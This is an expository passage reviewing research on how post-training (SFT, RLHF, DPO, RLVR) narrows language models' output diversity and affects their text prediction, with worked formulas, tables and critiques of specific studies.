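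This kind of collapse happens partly because the KL penalty hardly discourages it. *GIST* (2026), a paper on choosing training data for RLVR, notes that a model's shortfall from the best possible score is β times its KL divergence from the optimum. If two answers should each have a probability of one half, always giving the same one lowers the score by β × log 2. That is 0.02 when β is 0.03 and 0.0007 when β is 0.001, while the reward for a correct answer is 1. Even slight sampling noise can easily outweigh so small a difference.

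*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes that learning itself amplifies small differences. The model generates its own training examples, so a common answer appears more often and its probability gets more updates. In a simplified setting, where the model chooses from a list of outcomes and has one adjustable score for each, the ratio of two probabilities changes over training time $t$ as follows:

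$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the advantage of outcome $i$, meaning its reward minus the model's current average reward.

Suppose that A and B are both correct with a reward of 1, and C is wrong with a reward of 0. The average reward at the start is 0.8, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.2. A's term is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and B's is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so A becomes more likely relative to B, although both earn the same reward. The ratio of A to B starts at 1.7 to 1. Solving the equation for this case shows that it rises to 3.7 to 1 by the time the model is right 99 per cent of the time, and to 9.5 to 1 at 99.9 per cent.

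The paper overstates its result when it calls collapse inevitable even when rewards are equal. If every outcome has the same reward, every advantage is zero and nothing changes. The imbalance grows only while some wrong answers remain, or when chance in the sampling creates an imbalance. The proof also covers only the average reward, without a KL penalty, although the paper presents the equation as holding with one.

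Its remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by how often that outcome occurs. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a prompt, of which ten are A, four are B and two are C, and only A and B are correct. Without scaling, each correct answer gets a reward of 1, so A totals 10 and B totals 4. With scaling, each A gets 1.6 and each B gets 4, so both total 16.

The researchers applied this to GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, which compares each answer with others sampled for the same prompt. They trained Gemma 3 4B, a tuned model from Google, on puzzles with many valid solutions and measured the share of valid solutions that turned up in its samples:

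| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit a set of interventions | 16% | 44% |
| Block structures that match a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Logical expressions that fit given inputs and outputs | 9.5% | 61% |

These gains are much larger than MARA's in chat, but the puzzles suited the method because a program could list every valid solution and recognise when two answers were the same. Two essays are almost never identical, so somebody would first have to decide which essays count as the same outcome. Results also depended on the number of answers sampled. With four per prompt, the model recovered about 18 per cent of the causal graphs, hardly more than with GRPO.

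Scaling has another limitation when rewards are graded. Without a KL penalty, it makes probabilities proportional to the rewards, which in the original example would be 42, 37.5 and 21 per cent. C would be slightly more common than in the base model, although its reward is only half of A's. This would be a poor result for an assistant meant to give its best answers.

Dymetman gives another reason why tuning may not preserve equally correct answers. A real network cannot represent every distribution exactly, and the filtered model may be one it cannot represent. He compares two imperfect candidates on a prompt with three correct answers. The first is right 93 per cent of the time and keeps the correct answers close to their original proportions. The second is right 98 per cent of the time but gives one particular answer in 88 per cent of its replies. With his numbers, the second, narrower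 model scores higher whenever β is below about 0.06. Lowering β can therefore move a limited network away from the filtered model, even though it moves the ideal target closer to it.

These experiments do not clearly distinguish between the proposed causes. MARA and inverse probability scaling both give the model extra reward for rare good answers, which should increase variety regardless of what had reduced it. The runs that settled on "2" are better evidence that the optimum is not the only cause.

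### Raters who prefer familiar text

So far the rewards have been accurate measures of quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human preference data contain a typicality bias, meaning that people favour familiar text. They connect this to well-established findings in cognitive psychology. The probability that a base model gives to a text is a convenient measure of how familiar it is, so the learned reward can be written as true quality plus a familiarity bonus of weight α:

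$$r(y) = q(y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\big(q(y)/\beta\big)$$

The bonus raises the reference probabilities to a power greater than 1. If α is four times β, the exponent is 5, and three equally good answers that start at 50, 30 and 20 per cent end up at 92, 7 and 1 per cent. Without the bonus their probabilities would not have changed, so it could explain narrowing among equally good answers, which differences in quality cannot. A smaller β makes the effect stronger. With α at 0.4, the exponent is 5 when β is 0.1 and 21 when β is 0.02.

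Zhang and colleagues checked preference datasets and found that raters tended to choose the answer to which base models assigned higher probability, even when both answers were equally correct. Some of this apparent preference for familiar text could be a preference for clarity, since equally correct answers may differ in clarity and clear writing may also be more probable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that if the bias is real, collecting more comparisons will not remove it, because a reward model that predicts raters perfectly also reproduces their bias.

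*Verbalized Sampling* counters the narrowing without training, using a prompt that asks for several answers with their probabilities. The prompt's success is only weak evidence that raters caused the narrowing, because it should work whenever the alternatives are still available in the model.

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), a 2025 variant of DPO, changes the training data. For each prompt, it samples a pool of answers, then picks a rare, high-quality one as the preferred answer and a common, low-quality one as the rejected answer. This selection works against the familiarity bonus and could make α negative. If α/β were −0.5, the three answers would move to about 42, 32 and 26 per cent. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how developers build preference data, lists DivPO among several methods that try to keep good but unusual answers.

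DivPO can only choose among answers that the model already produces. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) compares it with MoDA, a method that gives the model numbered roles and rewards each role for differing from the others if its answer is good enough. MoDA scored 0.482 on a measure of how much answers differ in meaning, compared with 0.274 for the best DivPO model. The size of the gap isn't surprising, because MoDA's training directly rewarded distance in meaning, measured with the same kind of tool. MoDA also scored 7 percentage points higher on general tests of ability, which suggests that the extra variety did not come from worse answers.

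### Whole answers and single tokens

Typicality bias can have a very different effect from lowering the temperature, although both raise probabilities to a power. With an exponent of 2, typicality bias squares the probability of every whole answer and rescales, while a temperature of 0.5 squares the probability of every token and rescales.

Suppose a model begins its reply to "Are bugs real?" with "Yes" 60 per cent of the time and with "There" the other 40 per cent. After "Yes" it continues in ten equally likely ways, so each of those replies has a probability of 6 per cent. After "There" it always gives the same stock reply.

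- At a temperature of 0.5, the first token is "Yes" 69 per cent of the time (0.36 against 0.16). The stock reply falls from 40 to 31 per cent.
- Squaring the probabilities of whole answers gives 0.16 for the stock reply and 0.0036 for each of the other ten. The stock reply rises from 40 to 82 per cent.

The sampler uses only the next-token probabilities, and "Yes" is the more likely token. Sharpening over whole answers instead favours the most probable complete text. This helps a stock phrase, because all of its probability is on one wording. Alternatives that can be worded in many ways split their probability among those wordings, so they lose probability under sharpening even when they are more common in total.

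Rewards have a similar effect. The optimum for whole answers also determines a probability for each token, and *GIST* writes this in terms of a "soft value". The soft value of an unfinished answer is calculated from the rewards of all the ways in which the reference model might finish it, with the best endings counting most when β is small:

$$V(s) = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\exp(r(y)/\beta)\big]$$

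Training multiplies a token's probability by $\exp(\Delta V/\beta)$, where $\Delta V$ is the change in soft value when that token is added. A token becomes more likely if it leads towards better endings, however unlikely it was before. It can become more likely than tokens that used to rank above it, and changing the temperature can't undo this reordering.

Even when the ranking of options is intact, the gaps between their scores may be too large for a higher temperature to close. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts that called for an even choice between options. Tuned models gave the same option in more than 94 per cent of replies, and in some cases the top option's score was more than 14 points ahead. A 14-point lead means odds of about 1.2 million to one, which a temperature of 2 would only reduce to about 1,100 to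 one. By the formula for the optimum, at a β of 0.01, a reward difference of 0.14 would create this gap between two options that started out equally likely.

### How a small majority becomes unanimous

People also disagree about which answer is better. A standard reward model turns the share of people who prefer one answer into a difference in scores. If a share $s$ prefers A to B, the difference is $\log\big(s/(1-s)\big)$, which is 0.41 for a 60 per cent majority and 0.04 for 51 per cent. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the optimum gives A the following share of replies:

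| People who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, in which a minority's preferences have practically no influence on the output. They attribute this to the KL penalty, which ties the result to the reference model instead of to people's preferences, even when the reward model is exactly right about how many people prefer each answer. Setting β to 1 does not solve the problem in general. If the reference model favours B by 80 to 20, and 60 per cent of people prefer A, the optimum at β = 1 gives A in only 27 per cent of replies.

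Their alternative, preference matching, drops the comparison with the reference model and rewards the model for the entropy of its own answers. When the weight on entropy is exactly 1, the optimum is proportional to $\exp(r(y))$, so if people split 60/40 between two answers, the model gives those answers in the same ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that an entropy bonus with a small weight exaggerates differences in reward just as a small KL penalty does.

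A plain entropy bonus would also favour the enormous number of meaningless strings a model could write, so Xiao and colleagues developed a conditional version for natural language. In experiments with OPT and Llama models, this version matched human preferences 29 to 41 per cent better than standard RLHF by their own measure. It makes sense to match people's preferences between two styles of poem, but not their preferences for answers that repeat a common misconception.

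When developers know the right distribution, as with a coin flip or a die roll, they can train for it directly. *MaD-RL* (2026) counts how often each answer occurs in a set of samples and rewards the model for bringing these frequencies closer to a stated target. This method doesn't use human preferences, but for most open-ended requests nobody can specify the target.

### RLHF as Bayesian inference

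*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the same formula more favourably. Bayesian inference multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well the hypothesis fits the evidence, then rescales the results. Here the reference model is the prior, $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ plays the part of the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior, which training approximates. The KL penalty supplies the prior. Without the penalty, the objective is to find the answer with the highest reward.

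On this view, RLHF does not have to damage a good predictor. A commenter on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, the forum version of the paper, noted that the feedback would only select a conditional distribution that the predictor already contains. The tuned model would answer the way the base model continues a text known to be good.

The comparison also gives a reason to distrust a small β. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.02 raises the evidence term to the fifth power, which is equivalent to treating one piece of evidence as five independent pieces. This leads to far too much confidence, and the 99.6 per cent for answer A has a similar origin. Typicality bias adds another form of double counting, because the prior already favours familiar text and the raters favour it again.

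Actual training departs from the Bayesian ideal in other ways. The prior is usually the SFT model, not the base model. Developers stop training after a limited number of steps, and the network may settle on a few answers for the reasons Dymetman gives. RLVR runs without a KL penalty have no posterior to approximate. GX-Chen and colleagues cite work suggesting that GRPO may in practice have estimated the forward KL, although its designers meant to use the reverse.

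Finally, the formula applies to each prompt separately, but one network handles all of them. Developers calculate rewards and penalties only on their training prompts, so the objective does not determine how the model should continue a greentext or any other kind of document missing from those prompts. The model's behaviour on such documents depends on how the training changes generalise, and one has to test the model to find out.

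## How much diversity is lost, and at which stage of training

To measure how much diversity a model loses, researchers sample many replies to each prompt from copies of the model saved after each stage of training. They then score how much each set of replies varies, but different metrics can rank the same two sets in opposite orders.

### Measuring the variety in a set of replies

Suppose two models each answer "What should I do on a rainy Sunday?" four times. The first gives "Read a good book", "Curl up with a novel", "Spend the day reading" and "Find something to read". The second gives "Go to a museum", "Go to a concert", "Go to a café" and "Go to a gym".

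| | Reading suggestions | Outings |
|---|---|---|
| Different words | 15 of 17 | 7 of 16 |
| Different two-word sequences | 13 of 13 | 6 of 12 |
| Embedding distance | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Vendi score | 1.4 | 2.9 |

The first two rows count distinct n-grams, which are sequences of n words or tokens. By this count, the first model is about twice as varied as the second, even though its outputs all express one idea. Longer texts repeat more words, so researchers often use a version called EAD that corrects for length.

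Embedding distance comes closer to measuring differences in meaning. An embedding model converts each reply into a list of numbers, and replies with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of replies. The table uses assumed similarities of 0.9 between any two reading suggestions and 0.5 between any two outings.

The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different outputs. For K replies, one writes the similarities as a K × K matrix, divides it by K and finds its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1. The score is

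$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The score is 1 if all K replies are identical and K if they have nothing in common. The eigenvalues for the four reading suggestions are 0.925, 0.025, 0.025 and 0.025, which give a score of 1.4. The score isn't quite a count of ideas, because small differences between paraphrases add up. Sixteen reading suggestions with the same pairwise similarity of 0.9 would score 1.8.

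Embeddings can also miss disagreement. "The museum is open on Mondays" and "The museum is closed on Mondays" differ by one word, so their embeddings are likely to be close. To detect such cases, researchers use a classifier that estimates the probability that one text implies another and the probability that the two contradict each other. The set's score is 1 minus the average difference between these two probabilities. It is near 0 if the replies all imply one another, near 1 if they are unrelated and above 1 if contradictions outweigh implications.

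### RLHF compared with SFT

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) applied three of these measures to models from separate stages of training. They trained LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF at a β of 0.05. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. The RLHF model's summaries of a post varied much less than the SFT model's by the n-gram and embedding measures, but the contradiction score hardly differed between the two models.

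They also took one summary from each post, to check whether the RLHF model writes in a similar way whatever the input. Its summaries were again less varied than the SFT model's, but by a much smaller margin. They then used the reward model to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries for each post. These varied at least as much across posts as ordinary SFT summaries, so the reward model's preferences alone do not explain the drop.

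The result did not extend to general instructions, where Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity between the RLHF and SFT models. They suspected that their measures work poorly on long answers. Another possibility is that the SFT model already had little diversity for RLHF to reduce. Its training answers came from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with RLHF.

Strengthening the KL penalty made the summaries worse and less varied. This is hard to reconcile with the formula for the optimum, under which a large enough penalty coefficient β returns the SFT model with all its variety. The mismatch suggests that these training runs ended some distance from the optimum.

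The RLHF models beat the SFT models on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and by the most on the least familiar instructions. Kirk and colleagues therefore saw a trade-off between quality and variety, and suggested that SFT may be better for tasks such as story writing.

They did not measure the base model's diversity, so their results don't show how much variety SFT had already removed. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) measured diversity at each step of a controlled tuning setup. They separated the spread of next-token predictions from the variety of whole outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based tuning affect the two differently. Other researchers found the largest loss at different stages, some at DPO in story writing and others at SFT in reasoning.

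### Three ways of tuning one base model

The most detailed evidence comes from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published both the training data and the intermediate copies. All 13 of the models they tested have 7 billion parameters and descend from the same base model, through three lines of training:

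- **Think** is a reasoning model. Its SFT data were about 2.3 million synthetic answers with a chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer), all produced by two "teacher" models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and then RLVR without a KL penalty followed.
- **Instruct** answers directly. Its SFT stage used about 2.2 million examples without reasoning text, from a wider range of sources that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. It then went through DPO and RLVR too.
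- **RL-Zero** skips SFT and DPO. Its six versions come from reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mix.

The researchers gave each model 15 tasks, including summarising, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values. They drew 16 samples per prompt and removed any reasoning text, so the scores cover only the final answers. The table shows the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score, averaged over the tasks.

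| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think model lost most of its variety at SFT. The loss at that stage ranged from 45 per cent on an instruction-following test to 80 per cent on one set of news summaries. The Instruct model lost less than Think at SFT and more at DPO, particularly when summarising news and predicting the output of programs.

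The Instruct figure for SFT combines a sharp fall in variety with a partial recovery. Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think model that had already been through SFT, rather than from the base model. That first round of SFT had reduced variety to 62 per cent below the base model's level, and the second, on more mixed data, brought it back up to 38 per cent below.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to the data, and two teachers may well produce a narrower range of answers than many sources. But the two SFT stages also differed in their starting model, the presence of reasoning text and the kinds of task they covered. A direct test would keep all of these fixed and change only the number of teachers. Karouzos and colleagues also call for experiments that change the data directly.

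The average Vendi score across the tasks fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models. Sixteen paraphrases of the advice to read a book would score 1.8. On grade-school mathematics, the final scores were 1.3 and 1.5. Stories were the most varied at the start, with a score of 6.9, and ended at 2.6.

The stories also show how n-gram counts can mislead. Think's EAD score for them rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that tuned models use varied wording to express nearly the same content. Part of the rise could instead come from less repetition within each text, which also affects EAD, because base models often repeat themselves at low temperatures. The base model's EAD score was 0.36 with its developers' recommended sampler settings, which include a higher temperature.

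On questions about contested values, embedding distance fell by 78 per cent in both finished models. The contradiction score fell much less, from 1.09 to 1.04 for Think and to 0.95 for Instruct. So Think's answers still contradicted one another, although their embeddings had moved close together. The contradictions might reflect a real range of opinions or only inconsistency, and these measures cannot distinguish the two.

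RL-Zero's 93 per cent is weak evidence for skipping SFT and DPO, because the RL-Zero models also improved much less than Instruct and Think, and a model that has changed little will naturally keep most of its variety. They solved 50 to 61 per cent of the grade-school problems on a single attempt, against 56 per cent for the base model, 80 for Instruct and 93 for Think. An AI judge preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's in 97 per cent of comparisons, but preferred RL-Zero's in only about half.

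One RL-Zero model, trained for longer on code, did improve, from 1.6 to 66.5 per cent on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Its programs were about as varied as the base model's, with an average distance of 0.44 against 0.41. But the distance among its correct programs was only 0.07, so most of the variety came from mistakes.

### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

A model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes, but that reduction is harmless. To account for this, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety on six tasks with checkable answers, both over all outputs and over only the correct ones.

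On the grade-school problems, embedding distance fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in Think over all answers, and from 0.135 to 0.050 over correct answers. The drop among correct answers (0.085) is about 70 per cent of the total drop (0.121), and the rest comes from removing errors.

By the paper's own calculation, real narrowing accounts for 83 per cent of the lost diversity in following checkable instructions, 57 to 64 per cent in mathematics, 38 per cent in MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, and under 10 per cent in HumanEval. These shares depend on the method of calculation: applying the method used for the grade-school scores above to Think's average MBPP scores would give about 65 per cent instead of 38. With either method, tuning removed both errors and correct alternatives, in proportions that varied with the task.

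Losing correct alternatives makes it less useful to sample several answers. When the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each grade-school problem, the base model's accuracy rose by 24 percentage points and Think's by 0.4. Voting cannot fix errors when the answers are nearly identical, although Think also had little room to improve.

This method does not work for stories or questions about values, because there is no set of correct answers to compare. People are also most likely to want variety in these tasks.

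### Turning off the reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether reasoning models give uniform answers because their chain of thought leads to the same conclusion each time. They made the three Think models skip the reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section. On the grade-school problems, the finished model's embedding distance was 0.052 without reasoning and 0.051 with it, while its accuracy was 18 percentage points lower without reasoning. The uniformity was therefore already in the model's parameters and did not depend on writing out the reasoning.

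The paper reports no recovery of diversity on any task, which its own results contradict. Without reasoning, the finished model's embedding distance rose on all three summarising tasks:

| Texts to summarise | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.161 | 0.323 | 0.353 |
| News articles (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.091 | 0.220 | 0.279 |
| News articles (XSum) | 0.092 | 0.167 | 0.451 |

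The summaries also became worse. For Reddit posts, the share that an AI judge preferred to a reference summary fell from 38 to 12.5 per cent, so poor summaries may account for much of the extra variety. On the other twelve tasks, the score changed by less than 0.06 in either direction. The claim holds for mathematics, code and questions about values, but not for summarising. It covers only the answers, because the researchers did not measure how much the reasoning varied.

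### Limits of the Olmo results

All 13 models belong to one family and are the same size, so another developer's data could give a different pattern. The main comparison also used a single temperature, 0.6. Karouzos and colleagues checked the base model at its recommended settings, with a temperature of 1, and found that the main comparison's settings had lowered its embedding distance by 11 per cent on average. The main comparison therefore slightly understated the base model's variety, but this effect is small beside the 62 per cent loss at SFT. They did not repeat the check on the tuned models.

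For about six of the tasks, the training data overlapped with the test problems by 7 to 30 per cent. The researchers found the same patterns on the tasks without such overlap.

### Random numbers, games and creative writing

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared base models with popular tuned versions on tasks where predictability is a disadvantage: generating random numbers, playing rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek, and creative writing. The base models did consistently better. Tuned models favoured the number 7 when every number should have been equally likely, and in some game positions their moves were almost fully predictable.

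In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move at random with equal probability cannot be exploited. If a model plays rock 90 per cent of the time, an opponent who always plays paper wins nine rounds in ten. Tuning made models worse at this game, even though each move is legal and sensible on its own.

In creative writing, West and Potts found that the tuned models favoured pleasant writing over originality. This matches the Olmo results, in which tuned models wrote stories that were preferred but more similar to each other. West and Potts also found that models with better scores on common benchmarks tended to do worse on their tasks. They interpret this as a trade-off between abilities. Another possible explanation is that developers use more post-training to raise benchmark scores, and the extra training also reduces variety.

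Diversity can also be low between models, when different developers' assistants give similar replies. According to Karouzos and colleagues, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that tuned models of many families and sizes produce highly homogeneous outputs. This similarity has to be measured separately from diversity within a model, because two models could each repeat one answer without giving the same one. One possible cause is training on answers from other developers' models. Olmo learned to imitate answers written by Alibaba's QwQ, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's GPT models, so it may have picked up patterns from all three.

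### Models that vary too much

A base model is one possible standard for how varied outputs should be, but researchers who use a model to simulate a population want it to vary as much as people do. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* describes simulating different individuals either by raising the temperature or by giving the model different personal backgrounds in the prompt. As its title indicates, tuned models showed less diversity in these tests.

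However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, from September 2026, found errors in both directions when it compared four small instruction-tuned models with people. Its measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent replies to the same prompt match:

$$C = \sum_i p_i^2$$

A fair coin has a collision probability of 0.5, and a coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time has one of 0.98. If human answers vary like the fair coin and the model's answers vary like the biased one, dividing the model's value by the human value gives a ratio of about 2. The model varies too little if the ratio is above 1 and too much if it is below 1.

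The researchers gave each model a demographic profile and a question from one of three large opinion surveys. For three of the models, the median ratio of human to model variety was between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers were roughly one-third to two-thirds as varied as people's. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to the human level.

For code, each model wrote 32 programs per problem, and the researchers compared the structural variety of these programs with that of solutions submitted by people. The median ratio of model to human variety ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both of Google's Gemma models varied less than the human programmers, and both Qwen models varied more. The human programs had all passed the problem's tests, but the models' programs only had to parse as Python, so some of the extra variety may consist of errors, as it did in the Olmo results.

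The researchers then fine-tuned the models on real human answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10 per cent of 1 for every model and survey. On code, fine-tuning moved the ratios towards the human level, lowering them for the Gemma models and raising them for the Qwen models.

With less data, fine-tuning could reduce diversity. Qwen3.5-2B, which started near the human level, reached a ratio of 2.22 on one survey early in fine-tuning and recovered later. The paper shows mathematically how this can happen without any consistent bias. Suppose small samples lead half of all training runs to learn a 70/30 coin and the other half a 30/70 coin. The average across runs is fair, but each model has a collision probability of 0.58 instead of 0.5.

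The paper also proves that the gap in collision probability cannot exceed the square root of the forward KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's:

$$|C_{\text{model}} - C_{\text{human}}| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{human}}\,\|\,p_{\text{model}})}$$

A divergence of 0.01, for instance, limits the gap to 0.1. SFT minimises this divergence, so it should produce the right amount of variety if it has enough data from the right population. The same reasoning applies to narrow data, since a model that imitates two teachers well will be about as varied as those two teachers.

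### What "due to RLHF" can mean

The best evidence in these studies that optimising a reward fitted to human preferences reduced the variety of outputs is the summarising experiment by Kirk and colleagues. They compared the same model before and after RLHF and found a clear drop in variety. They found no such drop on general instructions.

The Olmo results do not involve RLHF in this sense. Think lost most of its variety when it was trained to imitate examples, before any training on preference pairs, and its reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, the model in which janus first described mode collapse, was also trained by imitation.

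RLHF may still have contributed through the data, as it may have for text-davinci-002. GPT-4, one source of Instruct's examples, had been trained with RLHF. None of these studies measured this effect. Measuring it would require comparing two SFT runs on the same prompts, one with human answers and one with answers from an RLHF-tuned model.

The loss at each stage also depends on what came before it. DPO removed 4 per cent of the base model's variety in Think and 23 per cent in Instruct, probably because Think had little left to lose after SFT removed 62 per cent. Both finished models kept slightly more than a third. If Think's developers had skipped SFT, DPO might have removed much of the variety that SFT did.

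## Whether tuned models still predict text as the base model does

A tuned model could answer "Are bugs real?" in the same words every time and still assign sensible probabilities to the next word of a news report. Low variety in a model's replies and poor prediction of other people's text are separate problems, so a test for one may miss the other.

### Three senses of "world model"

Writers on this subject use "world model" for at least three abilities: giving the right probabilities to the next token of any document, answering the way many different people would, and storing facts, whether or not the model ever writes them out. Base models have all three to some degree, because predicting a document often depends on who wrote it and what that person knew. Tuning could damage one ability without damaging the others. For example, a tuned model might know that the capital of Australia is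 Canberra but underestimate how often people write "Sydney".

Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning use "world model" to mean a model of how an environment changes when an agent acts. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) distinguishes this from generic prediction, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous".

### Perplexity on nine corpora

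Perplexity is the standard measure of a text predictor. It is the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

Lower perplexity is better, and a model that splits its probability evenly between ten tokens, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 10. For the text in which "heads" follows "the coin came up" 70 per cent of the time, the best possible perplexity at that word is 1.84. A model that gives "heads" a probability of 99 per cent has a perplexity of 4.0, so overconfidence alone can make a model score worse than one that treats the coin as fair, which has a perplexity of 2.0.

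In 2024, *Predicting vs. Acting* compared the base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with tuned versions of each. The nine test corpora included Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers, BBC stories published after the models' development, instruction data and three sets of chats with assistants. The tuned models had consistently higher perplexity, even on the chats. This may be because tuning teaches a model to write replies that score well, while a chat corpus also contains mediocre replies and the users' own messages. The models are now old, and the paper compares only base models with finished assistants, so its results don't show which stage of post-training raised perplexity.

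The researchers then trained every model further on text from the target corpora, but the tuned models still predicted text less well than the base models did. The researchers concluded only that the lost predictive ability is not trivial to recover, and left open whether it remains hidden in the parameters. They did not repeat the training with different random seeds.

Perplexity might have risen only because the tuned models were too confident, while their ranking of the possible next words stayed the same. To check, the researchers used the Shannon Game, which counts how many wrong guesses a model ranks above the right one. The test passages came from LAMBADA, a set of narratives in which the model predicts the final word.

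| Llama 2 model | Wrong guesses ranked above the right one | Final word exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 7.6 | 68% |
| 7B tuned | 10.0 | 57% |
| 70B base | 6.2 | 68% |
| 70B tuned | 8.6 | 66% |

The ranking had become worse, and a change of temperature could neither explain nor fix that. In the larger model, however, the top guess was almost as good as before, and most of the decline was among the lower-ranked guesses.

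Tuned models sometimes have lower perplexity than their base models. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) measured perplexity on messages that real users had sent to chatbots. On one collection, Llama 3 8B scored 98 as a base model and 26 after tuning. The base model probably handled the chat format poorly, since a base model with only 1 billion parameters scored 38 on the same messages. On a second collection, adding a short summary of what the user wanted cut the 8B base model's perplexity from 90 to 41, close to the tuned model's 36. Perplexity thus depends on the format and context as well as on the model. But when Naous and colleagues trained models to write users' messages, those that started from a base model reached lower perplexity than those that started from a tuned one, which agrees with the retraining result for Llama 2 and OLMo.

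### What perplexity leaves out about facts

None of these perplexity figures shows that tuning erased facts, because most tokens in a document depend on wording. Suppose that ten tokens in a 1,000-token article depend on factual knowledge. If a model loses all ten facts, and the probability of each of these tokens falls from 90 to 1 per cent, its average loss rises by only 0.045 and its perplexity by less than 5 per cent. If a model keeps every fact but its style changes enough to add 0.1 to the loss on each token, its perplexity rises by more than 10 per cent. Testing whether a model has kept its facts requires questions that depend on them.

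### Anchor spans

*Predicting vs. Acting* found that tuned models were very good at predicting their own text. On that text, their most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models on both their own text and human text. On human text, the tuned models were, if anything, slightly less certain than the base models, giving a non-negligible probability (above 10⁻⁸) to more tokens.

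To see how this confidence affected the models' output, the researchers sampled 100 replies to each of 80 prompts. They used nucleus sampling with p at 0.9 for the tuned models and 0.7 for the base models, which made short word sequences about equally varied in both. The tuned models' replies still overlapped far more. On average, their most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60 per cent of the replies to a prompt, and a quarter of the replies shared a 25-token sequence, about the length of a sentence.

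Counting repeated sequences ignores their order, so the team aligned the replies with MAFFT, a program biologists use to compare DNA and proteins. They called a passage an anchor span if it was at least 30 characters long and appeared at the same point of the alignment in at least 20 per cent of the replies. When asked about the differences between Python and JavaScript, tuned Llama 2 70B gave replies that shared several anchor spans in the same order, with more varied text between them. The base model's replies had no such structure. The overlap was greatest at the beginning and end of a reply, which fits the stock endings janus found in text-davinci-002.

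The researchers interpret anchor spans as an implicit blueprint for the answer. To look for signs of this blueprint inside Llama 2 7B, they trained linear probes, which are simple models, to use a layer's internal activity to predict tokens up to three steps beyond the next one. Probes on the tuned model predicted its own later tokens better than probes on the base model predicted the base model's. This might reflect planning, but stock phrases are also easy to predict without a plan.

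They also swapped the texts and found that the base model's activity predicted the tuned model's text better than the tuned model's activity predicted the base model's. They suggest that tuning may leave a model with a subset of the base model's information. But almost any reader would find the tuned model's text easier to predict. A fairer comparison would have both models predict the same text, as the perplexity tests do.

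### The argument that acting conflicts with predicting

*Predicting vs. Acting* presents this narrowing as a trade-off for acting well. A prompt leaves most features of a good answer open, and a base model chooses them at random as it writes. It also treats its own mistakes as part of the document, so one incoherent token can spoil what follows. If each token has a 0.1 per cent chance of being incoherent, a 500-token answer has a 39 per cent chance of containing at least one such token.

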